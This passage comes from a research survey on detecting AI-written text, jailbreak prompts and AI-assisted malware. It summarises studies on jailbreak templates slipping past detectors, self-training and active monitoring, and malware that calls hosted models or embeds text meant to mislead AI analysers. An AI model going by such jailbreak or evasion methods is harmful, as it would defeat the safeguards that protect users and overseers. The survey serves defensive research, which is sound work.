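Much of the detectors' earlier success came from obvious features of GPT-4o's posts, such as emoji use and length. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every GPT-4o post had more emojis than every human post, the original GPT-4o scored 0.92 and the fine-tuned version scored 0.05. Fine-tuning also removed almost all of the difference in length. It made the posts harder for people to recognise as well. In an experiment with 250 participants, accuracy was 61% for the original GPT-4o and 54% for the fine-tuned version.

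Dawkins and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on posts from one model and tested it on posts from others. This is close to the experiment needed to test whether shared lineage makes models' output recognisable. The table gives accuracy for two of the original models and their fine-tuned versions. Small differences from the previous table presumably come from separate training runs.

| Trained on posts from | Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
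|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.6% | 50.5% | 97.8% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 80.1% | 75.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 50.4% | 99.6% | 50.5% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 57.9% | 68.2% | 67.9% | 71.9% |

A model's lineage was almost no help in predicting whether a detector would work on it. The detector trained on Llama 3 8B was 97.8% accurate on GPT-4o, another company's model, but no better than guessing on a direct descendant of Llama 3 8B that had been fine-tuned on human posts. Models used as supplied seem to share a style of posting that a detector can learn from any of them, which fits with the small drop in accuracy on new models in the other studies. Fine-tuning on human posts removes much of that style, so a detector trained on Llama's output may not work on the thousands of models derived from Llama. Derived models that still write like Llama, as some with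 their safeguards removed may do, could be much easier to detect, but this experiment did not include any.

The researchers conclude that even closely related fine-tuned models are a poor substitute for the one being detected, but their figures can also be read more hopefully. On fine-tuned GPT-4o, a detector trained on posts from a fine-tuned Llama was 67.0% accurate. That is only five points below a detector trained on fine-tuned GPT-4o's own posts, and 17 points above one trained on posts from the original GPT-4o. A defender could therefore improve detection somewhat by fine-tuning several open models and adding their output to the training data. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because all the fine-tuned models in this study learned from the same collection of human posts, and someone else's private model would have learned from different ones.

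The study covers only short English posts from one platform, and longer texts are usually easier to detect. For social media, Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining text detection with evidence about the account and the accounts it acts with.

### Commercial detectors

Companies that sell detectors report much better results, mostly on longer texts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) compared three commercial detectors with a free RoBERTa model on 1,992 human passages from six genres and on matching text from four leading models. The commercial detectors were clearly better. Pangram, one of the three, produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages and slightly more on short ones.

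Pangram's detector is trained, so it may miss text from new models. When a new model comes out, the company runs a quick test before retraining the detector. Its test on Meta's Llama 4, with a detector trained on text from Llama 2 and 3, used only 11 prompts, too few to establish a reliable miss rate. In announcing version 3.3 in spring 2026, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that its detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and said the update focused on reducing such misses.

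Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested a slightly later version of Pangram and two competitors in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT's release, and 594 passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Half of the machine passages came from a short, plain prompt, and the other half from a prompt to imitate a particular author's style.

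| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Plain prompt: missed | Imitated style: missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

GPTZero did far better here than on the fine-tuned models' posts. The passages were much longer, and none of the models had been fine-tuned for the test. Imitation still made text much harder to detect, especially in scientific writing, where the three products missed between 24% and 29% of imitated passages. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitated text to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

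Pangram has since released a larger detector. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUC of 0.9916. It also reports better results than the previous version on unfamiliar text and against attempts to avoid detection. The researchers work for Pangram, which sells the detector, and the error rates come from the company's own benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026).

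The AUC of 0.9916 must come from a different test or a different score than the error rates. A detector that catches 99.66% of machine text while flagging 0.0041% of human text must have an AUC of at least 0.9965, because its detection rate can only rise as the threshold falls. Both figures may still be correct, but the discrepancy shows why a single headline result is hard to interpret.

Pangram 4's false positive rate of about one in 24,000 would be remarkable if it held in general use, since it would mean only 41 false alarms among a million human posts. Epoch AI's test is too small to check a rate that low, even for the earlier version it tested. It found no errors in 495 passages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the documentation for version 4.1 excludes AI translations and lists of references from the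 product's intended use, and warns of errors when users extract text from PDFs.

### The limit on any detector

Better training cannot help a detector if human and machine texts are too alike. In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) calculated the best AUC that any detector could achieve. This limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text, which is the most by which the share of machine texts that any rule flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags. TV is 0 if people and the model write every possible text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

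The limit follows from this definition. A detector that flags a share x of human texts can flag at most x + TV of machine texts, and never more than all of them. AUC is the average detection rate over all values of x from 0 to 1, so averaging this maximum gives:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the best possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.2, it is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. By the same reasoning, at a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate can be at most 51% in the first case and 21% in the second. More training data or computing power would not raise any of these limits.

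The formula holds for any value of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues are pessimistic because they also assume that TV will shrink as models get better at imitating people. Nobody can calculate TV directly for real writing, because there are too many possible texts, but a detector's accuracy sets a minimum for it. On a test that is half human and half machine text, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, so an accuracy of 71.6% means that TV is at least 2 × 0.716 − 1, or about 0.43.

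RoBERTa reached that accuracy on posts from fine-tuned GPT-4o, the hardest generator for it in the study by Dawkins and colleagues. Allowing for sampling error, the limit on AUC for those posts is therefore at least 0.84. GPTZero's 49.4% was far below what was possible, because it missed usable differences between the posts and human writing. At least in this case, the problem was a lack of suitable training data rather than the theoretical limit.

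Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a defender can often examine more than one text from the same source. Unless TV is exactly zero, small differences add up over many texts, and the best possible AUC approaches 1. The number needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as many texts.

Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine posts is 0.2 and a detector classifies about 60% of each correctly. A majority vote over 101 independent posts from one account will then be right about 98% of the time. At 71.6% accuracy per post, 25 posts are enough for about 99%. A platform may well have that many posts from a suspicious account, but someone checking a single email does not.

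This reply depends on the texts being independent and from the same source. An account holder can mix human and machine posts, or publish many versions of one message, and near copies add little new evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues also describe the best possible detector, whereas a real one may repeat the same mistake. Shen and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 60.4% of human texts from unfamiliar domains. At that error rate, a majority vote over 25 texts per person would wrongly flag about 86% of human writers, even if the errors were independent.

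## Jailbreak detectors over ten months, and what retraining recovers

A company that hosts a model can keep its users' recent prompts and retrain its jailbreak detector as often as it likes. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used a time-ordered test borrowed from malware research to measure how quickly such a detector goes out of date and how much of the lost performance retraining recovers.

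### A dated collection of jailbreaks

The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each jailbreak combines a harmful request with a template written to get past a model's safety training. One template works with many requests, so people share the effective ones. The study left out attacks that span several messages and those that work for only one request.

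About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. The researchers took 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks, and used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate each template's votes on each day. They then drew ten jailbreaks for every day of the period. About half the draws favored templates with more total votes, to imitate novices who pick something well known. The rest favored templates that were gaining votes faster, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest trend.

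Most of the other 900 or so came from an existing dataset of prompts posted on sites such as Reddit and Discord. The researchers had to relabel this dataset by hand, and only about a third of its 2,674 distinct "jailbreaks" met their definition. They added a different request to each template that lacked one, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising requests.

### Nine months without an update

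Piet and colleagues built their detector by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on the first month of prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Its performance fell much less than that of the Android malware detectors, but a company that relied on the first figure would let through about 27 times as many jailbreaks as it expected.

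A false positive rate of 0.1% is also about what a hosted service needs for half its alarms to be correct if one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak. In the researchers' own collection, about one prompt in six is a jailbreak.

The data probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use each template about 39 times on average, so many of the later ones repeat an earlier text with a new request attached. Nearly all the jailbreaks come from different sources than the harmless prompts, so a detector could partly learn to tell the sources apart. The researchers also assumed that attackers, unlike malware developers, did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

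### Learning from its own labels

The usual way to update a detector is to have people label new examples, which is expensive when there are thousands of prompts a week. Piet and colleagues tried self-training, in which the detector supplies the labels. People label only the first month of prompts. The detector trained on that month then labels every prompt from the following week as a jailbreak or harmless. The researchers treat those labels as correct, add the prompts to the training data, and train a new detector on all of it. The new detector labels the next week's prompts, and the process repeats.

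Over the nine months, weekly self-training cut the average miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining with human labels for every prompt also gave 0.3%. The 4.2% estimate, for the detector without updates, is less certain (plus or minus two percentage points over ten runs), but even the low end of that range is several times the rate after retraining.

A detector can learn from its own labels. Suppose a detector flags any prompt that shares at least 60% of its wording with a known jailbreak, and people replace a random fifth of a jailbreak's wording each week. The new version shares 80% of its wording with the original after one week, 64% after two and about 51% after three, so a frozen detector misses it from the third week. A self-trained detector can keep catching it by comparing each version with the previous week's, which it has already labelled as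 a jailbreak and which always shares 80% of the wording.

Suppose someone writes a jailbreak that shares only 30% of its wording with any earlier one. The detector labels it harmless and then trains on that label, which makes it more likely to miss similar prompts the following week. Self-training therefore works only if most new jailbreaks resemble recent ones, as they did in this dataset. The frozen detector's confidence when classifying jailbreaks fell slowly over the months, so the weekly labels were almost always right.

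The method was less reliable with a poorer start or less frequent updates. The table gives miss rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Human labels at the start | Retraining | Frozen detector | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
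| One week | Every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

With only a week of human labels, self-training did worse than leaving the detector unchanged. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training still cut misses from 4.5% to 2.7%, but retraining every two months did not reduce them. The researchers ran most of these variations only once, so a difference of half a percentage point could be due to chance.

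The choice of model mattered too. TinyLlama, about a third the size of Llama 3.2, missed 6.5% of jailbreaks without retraining, 5.4% with self-training and 0.3% with human labels. When the researchers trained only a final classification layer on top of Llama 3.2's unchanged weights, self-training raised the miss rate from 3.6% to 4.4%, while human labels cut it to 0.1%. Human labels worked in every version of the experiment, but self-training needed a good initial detector.

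A detector that trains on its own labels can hold steady for many months and then fail. In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) tested DroidEvolver, a malware detector that updates itself with its own verdicts on new Android apps. Its accuracy was mediocre but fairly steady for the first 20 months of a two-year test. It deteriorated in the last four months because wrong labels made the detector worse, which led to more wrong labels. A ten-month test would have ended before this decline, so the ten months of jailbreak data are too short to show that self-training is safe to leave running.

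### Judging a prompt by its effect

Piet and colleagues designed a second method, active monitoring, for jailbreaks unlike any earlier ones. It relies on the fact that a jailbreak, however it is worded, has to make a model do something it would normally refuse. The monitor first checks whether the model's response to a prompt was harmful. If so, another model separates the suspected jailbreak template from the request. The monitor then tests whether the template also draws harmful answers to other kinds of request, and flags the prompt if enough of them do. The method doesn't require training on labelled jailbreaks.

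At a false positive rate of 1%, the self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. Active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, because it ignores any prompt whose response looks harmless. Many of the missed attempts had failed, which matters little. But some were working jailbreaks, paired with a mild request, that someone could reuse for something worse. The researchers expect the monitor to catch a popular template on a later use.

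Active monitoring did much better than the self-trained detector on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested both on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that produced harmful responses, active monitoring caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. If many such prompts had arrived during the ten months, the detector would have labelled most of them harmless and then trained on those wrong labels.

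Combining the two methods without human review is less attractive. Running active monitoring on every prompt the detector had passed raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. Among a million prompts with 1,000 jailbreaks, that would mean about one more jailbreak caught and 1,000 more false alarms. Piet and colleagues suggest having analysts review what the monitor finds and add any new type of jailbreak to the detector's training data.

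Both methods depend on a hosted service, because the detector needs a steady supply of recent prompts and active monitoring also needs the model's responses. Neither is available for a model that someone runs locally. If another developer has already removed the model's safeguards, the user does not need a jailbreak.

The prompts also date from 2023, when chatbots were easier to fool than they are now and a few widely shared templates worked on many of them. If people now rely more on long conversations or on attacks written by other models, a detector could become outdated faster than this one did.

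### What a few human labels are worth

Piet and colleagues mainly compared having people label every new prompt with having them label none. Malware researchers have also measured options in between, such as active learning. In this method, the detector selects a small number of new items for people to label, usually those it classifies with the least confidence.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury and colleagues retrained DREBIN and MaMaDroid every month on newly labelled apps from 2015 and 2016. The table gives each detector's average monthly F1 over the two years.

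| Apps that people label each month | Labels over two years | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Least certain 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Least certain 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Least certain 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The first few labels help the most. Labelling about 30 apps a month gave DREBIN more than half the improvement it got from labelling every app, and labelling more than a quarter of the apps added almost nothing. The researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day, or about 58,000 in two years, so it could easily label 5% of the apps but not all of them.

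Even with every app labelled, DREBIN's score stayed well below the 0.91 it had reached when the researchers shuffled the dates. A detector retrained at the end of each month still has to classify that month's new malware before anyone has labelled it.

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, looked for a better way to choose which apps to label. (Wagner later took part in the jailbreak study.) They trained a neural network to represent apps as points, with members of the same malware family very close together, different malware families fairly close, and harmless apps far from all malware. For each new app, the method assumes the network's prediction is correct and checks how well it fits the labels of the nearest training apps. If an app lies between harmless and malicious neighbours, neither label fits well, so the method sends the app to an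 analyst.

The table compares the miss rates of this method and a simpler linear classifier that selects the apps with the least certain predictions for labeling. Both flagged fewer than 1% of harmless apps throughout.

| Labels per month | Linear classifier, 2013–2018 | New method, 2013–2018 | Linear classifier, 2020–2021 | New method, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
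| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

On the older apps, a classifier without updates missed an average of 38% of malware, but 50 labels a month recovered most of the loss. Results were much worse on the newer apps, where the new method missed more than a quarter of the malware with 50 labels a month and did no better with 200. This malware should have been fairly easy to detect, because the researchers included only samples that more than 15 antivirus products had flagged.

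The ransomware family Mecor shows why the choice of apps to label matters. In June 2014, both the new method and the linear classifier missed every Mecor app, and these apps made up 47% of the malware that the detectors missed. The new method selected some of them for labelling that month, and its F1 score rose from 0.83 in June to 0.94 in July. The linear classifier selected none, and its score stayed low for the rest of the year.

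If reviewers label only the items a detector scores as uncertain, they will never see its confident mistakes. The text detector that Shen and colleagues tested had the same problem, since almost none of its false alarms had scores in the uncertain range. Self-training would have been worse for the malware classifier, because it would have added the Mecor apps to its training data as harmless.

Recovery within a month is also a best case. Chen and colleagues simulated the analysts with verdicts that antivirus products had reached later, which they could look up at once and treated as correct. A company that had to label programs before those verdicts settled would sometimes train on wrong labels. People can read a jailbreak prompt much faster than they can analyse a program, so human labels may be cheaper and quicker for jailbreak detectors. But the hand-checking of the 2,674 supposed jailbreaks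 suggests that people also need a clear definition of a jailbreak.

### Refusing to judge

A detector can also leave an item unclassified if it looks too unfamiliar, so that an analyst or a slower test can check it, which researchers call rejection. Pendlebury and colleagues tried a simple version that set aside apps when DREBIN's confidence was low. Without any new labels, DREBIN scored 0.72 on the remaining apps, about the same as with 709 labels, but it had set aside 10,283 apps, or roughly one in seven. Rejection did not help MaMaDroid, whose score fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

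Barbero and colleagues built a more careful system called Transcendent. It compares each new app with earlier apps of the class that the detector has assigned to it:

p = number of earlier apps in that class that look at least as unusual / number of earlier apps in that class

For example, if the detector calls an app harmless but only two of 100 earlier harmless apps look at least as unusual, p is 0.02. Transcendent sets the app aside if p is below a threshold, which the researchers choose using older data.

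The researchers trained DREBIN on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years without updating it, and its average F1 was 0.48. With the best version of Transcendent that used only this comparison, the average was 0.95 on the apps it did not reject. When the researchers instead set thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities, the average was only 0.53. The benefit of rejection therefore depends on how well the test identifies unfamiliar items. Kaya and colleagues found the same with sandbox-trained detectors, which still missed most malware on real computers after rejecting unfamiliar traces.

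The 0.95 leaves out every app that Transcendent set aside, about 26 a day on average. That is around 800 a month, twice the most labels that Chen and colleagues allowed in a dataset with a similar number of apps per month. The share of apps set aside also rose every year. Setting apps aside prevents many of an old detector's errors, but it does not improve the detector, and someone still has to decide whether each of those apps is safe.

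For an online service, that decision can have more than two outcomes. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a platform looking for fake accounts. It could ask the owners of doubtful accounts to pass a simple test to show they are human, and require proof of identity only when the detector is confident that an account is fake.

### Retraining only after an alarm

A company can also use a rising rejection rate as a sign that its detector needs retraining. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested three other automatic alarms. They used 23,190 apps from five Android malware families, sorted each family by date and split it into batches of 50. For each batch, they could train a classifier on the first 30 apps and test it on the other 20.

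The researchers' best alarm learns the range that contains most apps in one batch, then counts how many apps in the next batch fall outside it. If the ratio of apps outside to apps inside changes by more than a set amount, the researchers retrain the classifier. The table gives the results for a neural network.

| When the researchers retrained | Average accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
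| Never | 82.5% | all |
| After an alarm | 94.9% | about 65% |
| After every batch | 96.7% | none |

Retraining after an alarm therefore recovered about 87% of the accuracy that constant retraining did, with roughly a third of the work. But the classifiers only told malware families apart, and the data included no harmless apps, so the results don't measure false alarms on ordinary software. The researchers also chose the classifiers' settings using the test data, and describe the accuracies as an upper bound on performance. Some of the dates must be wrong, since a few go back to 2005, three years before the first Android phone went on sale.

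The method may reduce computing more than it reduces human work. The alarm uses no labels, but the researchers had already sorted the apps by family before forming the batches, which a company receiving unidentified files could not do. Each retraining also needs 30 labelled apps from the new batch. The alarm cannot go off until a batch is complete, which took an average of 24 days for the Airpush family and 81 days for Agent, according to the recorded dates.

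An alarm might be more useful to a company that already self-trains its detector every week. Computing would be a minor concern, and the main danger would be a sudden change that makes the detector's own labels unreliable. An alarm could prompt the company to pause self-training and have people label some recent prompts, but it would have to come within days, before the detector had trained on many of its own mistakes.

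*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) specifies a test of that delay for Windows malware, using weekly batches from EMBER2024. The test counts the weeks between a significant drop in a detector's performance and the alarm, and compares several alarms with the simple rule of retraining when measured performance falls. All of them must have the same false-alarm rate, because an alarm that went off every week would always show a short delay.

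## Reports of AI-assisted malware in use

Criminals write some malware with a model's help, and it then runs like any other program. Other malware calls a model while running, for example to choose its next action. Reports of "AI malware" often include a third type, ordinary malicious programs that use an AI company's name, such as a password stealer inside a fake ChatGPT installer. The name does not change what the program does, so a count that combines all three types is a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers.

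The largest published figures count attacks in which malware or unwanted software posed as an AI service. Kaspersky (2026) detected more than 92,000 of these attacks between January and early May 2026, and fake ChatGPT applications accounted for 49% of them. Kaspersky's *Malware attacks on SMBs disguised as AI services surged by five times* (2026) reports 33,300 such attacks on small and medium-sized businesses from January to April, almost five times as many as a year earlier. Kaspersky gives only examples of AI-written code. Its July report (Kaspersky, 2026) names two campaigns that used such code, FunkSec and RevengeHotels, but gives no figure for the share of all malware that contains it.

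Individual investigations show a similar balance. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* covers 86 customer cases from the year to June 2026 that staff at the security company had tagged as involving AI. Analysts confirmed 34 as attacks. Another 27 mentioned AI only incidentally, and 25 were false alarms in which harmless AI coding tools had triggered behavioural detection. Four further cases brought the total to 38 attacks, and in 35 of these the attackers exploited AI brands or products, most often the name of Anthropic's Claude. Only three attackers seem to have used AI to build or test their tools, and Sophos considers the evidence for one of those circumstantial. It had not confirmed any model-calling malware among its customers.

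### Unit 42's 405 samples

In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to measure how much of this malware reaches real computers. It gathered 405 samples from VirusTotal, published research and its own sandbox service, accepting any in which AI was part of the malware, its delivery or just its branding. It then searched for their hashes in telemetry from customers' endpoints covering December 2024 to June 2025.

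Unit 42 found 12 of the samples, or 3%, on customers' computers. All 12, listed in the table, had raised alerts. Many of the other samples were researchers' demonstrations, some of which could attack only the machine they ran on. Companies had uploaded others to test their own defences, and some samples used AI only in their branding.

| Malware | Samples | Connection with AI, according to Unit 42 |
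|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a model wrote part of the code |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a "trojanized AI application" |
| Oyster, hidden in a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | Attackers use AI to write delivery code quickly |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Earlier reporting linked it to an AI-enabled attack |
| A fake component of a security product | 1 | It arrived alongside AI-branded lures |

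Of the study's 12 samples, only FunkSec is a fairly clear case of AI-written malware, and Unit 42 does not describe any of the samples as calling a model. The study's text mentions seven FunkSec builds, but its sample list has eight, which is the number needed for a total of 12.

Developers compiled the seven builds between 1 and 6 January 2025, a pace that Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI assistance. This is weak evidence, because a programmer can change a few lines and rebuild a program many times a day without AI. Unit 42 gives no comparable figure for ransomware written by people.

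Recipe Lister was the most widespread, reaching more than 50 organisations and raising over 9,600 alerts. Its digital signature initially kept static checks from flagging it. Behavioural analysis then picked up two warning signs, a signer that was rare among the organisation's programs and file contents that looked packed or encrypted. A sandbox confirmed that the file was malicious. Unit 42 reports that no copy ran on a protected computer.

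From these results, Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs, and that existing methods detect it.

### What twelve alerts can establish

Unit 42 could count a program only if someone had already recognised it as malicious and connected it with AI. Suppose 100 AI-written programs reach a vendor's customers and its products detect 60. If nobody identifies the other 40, a study like this will count only the 60 and find that 100% triggered alerts. It would also find 100% if the products detected only 20 and nobody identified the other 80.

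If another company had discovered malware that Palo Alto Networks' products missed, the malware's hash might have appeared in the endpoint records without an alert. That never happened, which is mildly encouraging. But even for known malware, 12 alerts out of 12 are compatible with a true alert rate as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence. Eight of the samples are builds of one program, and counting each of the five kinds of malware only once lowers that limit to about 55%.

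The endpoint records are also old, ending in June 2025, 14 months before the study appeared. Any sample that first appeared after that could count among the 405 but not the 12, which would make the 3% too low. Open-weight models had overtaken the best closed models of June 2025 well before August 2026, based on the AI Security Institute's estimate of how far they trail closed ones. Attackers have changed their methods too. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has seen state-backed and criminal groups use systems of several AI agents to speed up intrusions.

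Unit 42 says that about 97% of the samples exist only in research collections, sandboxes and testing platforms. Its records cannot establish this because they cover only one company's customers, and a program absent from those computers may have infected others. The company was also assessing the performance of products it sells.

Even if AI-written malware is as easy to detect as other malware, security products may miss much of it, because behavioural detectors did poorly in the endpoint tests by Kaya and colleagues.

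### A script that nobody had seen before

On 3 June 2026, an intruder used stolen credentials to log in to an organisation's server and, within minutes, ran a script that listed the network's users and computers. *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, by the security company Huntress, explains why the company's analysts think a model wrote the script. It tried five ways of finding the same server, when a person would usually choose one or two. It also contained an example name that the intruder had not replaced, and it produced a neatly formatted summary of the data it collected.

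The script was new, so there was no known hash or signature to match. Huntress reconstructed it from a Windows log that records the contents of scripts as they run. Huntress does not say that anything stopped the script. About half an hour later, the intruder started a tool for copying files to cloud storage, and Huntress's account suggests that some data left the network.

AI was not essential to this attack. People could already write one-off scripts, and antivirus products have long had to deal with programs that appear on only one machine. But a model makes such scripts available to intruders who lack the skill to write them. Defenders already knew the other two tools used in the intrusion, so signatures and blocklists could still help against part of the attack.

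Arctic Wolf, another security company, searched for AI-written code on a much larger scale. Between February 2025 and February 2026, it found 22,331 files in malware collections that matched its rules for traces of AI, such as emoji, lengthy comments or leftover chatbot text. When Arctic Wolf collected the files, signature-based antivirus products detected nothing in about 8,700 of them (39%).

Arctic Wolf and Unit 42 measured different things, so this result does not contradict Unit 42's perfect score. Unit 42 counted alerts from a full set of defences on malware that had reached customers. Arctic Wolf counted detections by signatures alone, and many of its files may never have reached a victim. Some could not run because the model had written code that relied on a nonexistent component. Others may be harmless, since no antivirus product had flagged them and honest programmers also use emoji.

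Arctic Wolf tested a selection of the files in its laboratory, where its own endpoint product blocked "the majority" before they could run. The company gives no percentage. The two sets of results suggest that defences beyond signatures catch many AI-written programs, but neither provides a detection rate that a customer could rely on.

Arctic Wolf's figures do not show steady growth either. The company counted 1,441 files in March 2025 and between about 1,300 and 2,500 in each of the next 11 months. The real number could still have risen if newer models left fewer of the traces that Arctic Wolf's rules detect.

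### Malware that calls a model

A program that calls a model usually contains instructions for the model and a way of reaching it, and defenders can search for both. Cisco's security research group, Talos, released an open-source toolkit for this purpose in September 2026. The toolkit uses only information about a file, such as text extracted from it and records of its behaviour in a sandbox (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*), so analysts do not have to download or run the malware themselves.

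CAIRN has up to 24 filters for finding candidates, including one for programs that may run a model locally. It then sorts the evidence into three levels. The lowest level is for files that contain some trace of AI. The middle level is for files with a combination of traces that suggests the program uses AI as part of an attack. The highest level is for files that match a named malware family.

A legitimate program with a built-in chatbot would also reach the lowest level, so that level is not evidence of harm. CAIRN is also much better suited to finding malware that calls a model than malware that a model helped to write, because the finished code of the second kind may contain no reference to AI.

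Talos's first published discovery with the toolkit was CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. It asks up to four commercial models to vote on its next action and carries out the winning choice. Malware of this kind normally takes orders from a server that the attacker controls, which defenders can find and block, but CLOSEDQUORUM does not need such a server.

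However, *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) reports no confirmed use of the program against a victim. The public version contains dummy credentials for the models, so Talos worked out the design from the code and never observed a complete run. The discovery is good evidence that someone is trying to build such malware, but not that it works reliably.

Some malware also contains text intended to mislead AI systems that analyse it. Markovic (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* that Talos traced one example to a security instructor, and that the text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers. Such text could become a problem for detectors that use a language model to read sandbox reports, like the one Saul and colleagues built.

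### Hosted and open-weight models in the reports

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that over the previous year attackers had moved from using AI to save time to deploying malware that uses AI. ThaiCERT's *Google Warns* (2025) describes one example, PromptFlux, which queries Google's Gemini for ways to disguise its own code. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported another example, HONESTCUE, experimental malware that uses Gemini to write code for a later stage of an attack.

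Another example, PromptSteal, which Ukraine's computer emergency team calls LAMEHUG, uses an open-weight model. Sophos identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder, which the malware accessed through Hugging Face. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Russian military hackers used PromptSteal against Ukrainian organisations. Ukraine's government discovered it in July 2025, just after Unit 42's endpoint records end.

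The table includes these programs, CLOSEDQUORUM and a remote-control tool that Sophos found at a financial company.

| Malware | What the model did | Model | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFlux | Suggested ways to disguise the code | Gemini | Google's service |
| HONESTCUE | Wrote code for a later stage | Gemini | Google's service |
| PromptSteal | Wrote commands | Qwen2.5-Coder (open-weight) | A service on Hugging Face |
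| CLOSEDQUORUM | Voted on the next action | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | Commercial services |
| Remote-control tool | Helped to write the program | Claude | Anthropic's service |

In all five cases, the model ran on servers the attacker did not control, so the company running those servers could have blocked the requests. This was true even of PromptSteal, which used an open-weight model. Billy Leonard, a technical lead in Google's threat intelligence group, told Axios that his team was closely watching the malware's use of an open model.

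Running that model on a victim's computer would be difficult to hide, because its 32 billion parameters would take up about 16 gigabytes even if compressed to four bits each. Someone who only wants help writing malware can avoid this problem by running the model on their own machine.

Model companies' reports mostly cannot reveal this kind of use. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that 560 of them, or 67%, had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. But Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail about them, so the 67% may not apply to all the accounts it banned. The figure also does not cover people who used another company's model or ran one themselves.

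Evidence about locally run models tends to come from leaks and leftover files. Sophos cites leaked chats from a ransomware group, The Gentlemen, in which someone promoted a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 with its safeguards removed. The chats show the group's interest but do not link the model to a particular attack. Arctic Wolf found many references to DeepSeek, whose R1 model is also open-weight, in the files it analyzed. But some contained citation marks typical of DeepSeek's web-search mode, which suggests that their developers used the company's hosted chatbot.

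### How investigators learn that AI was involved

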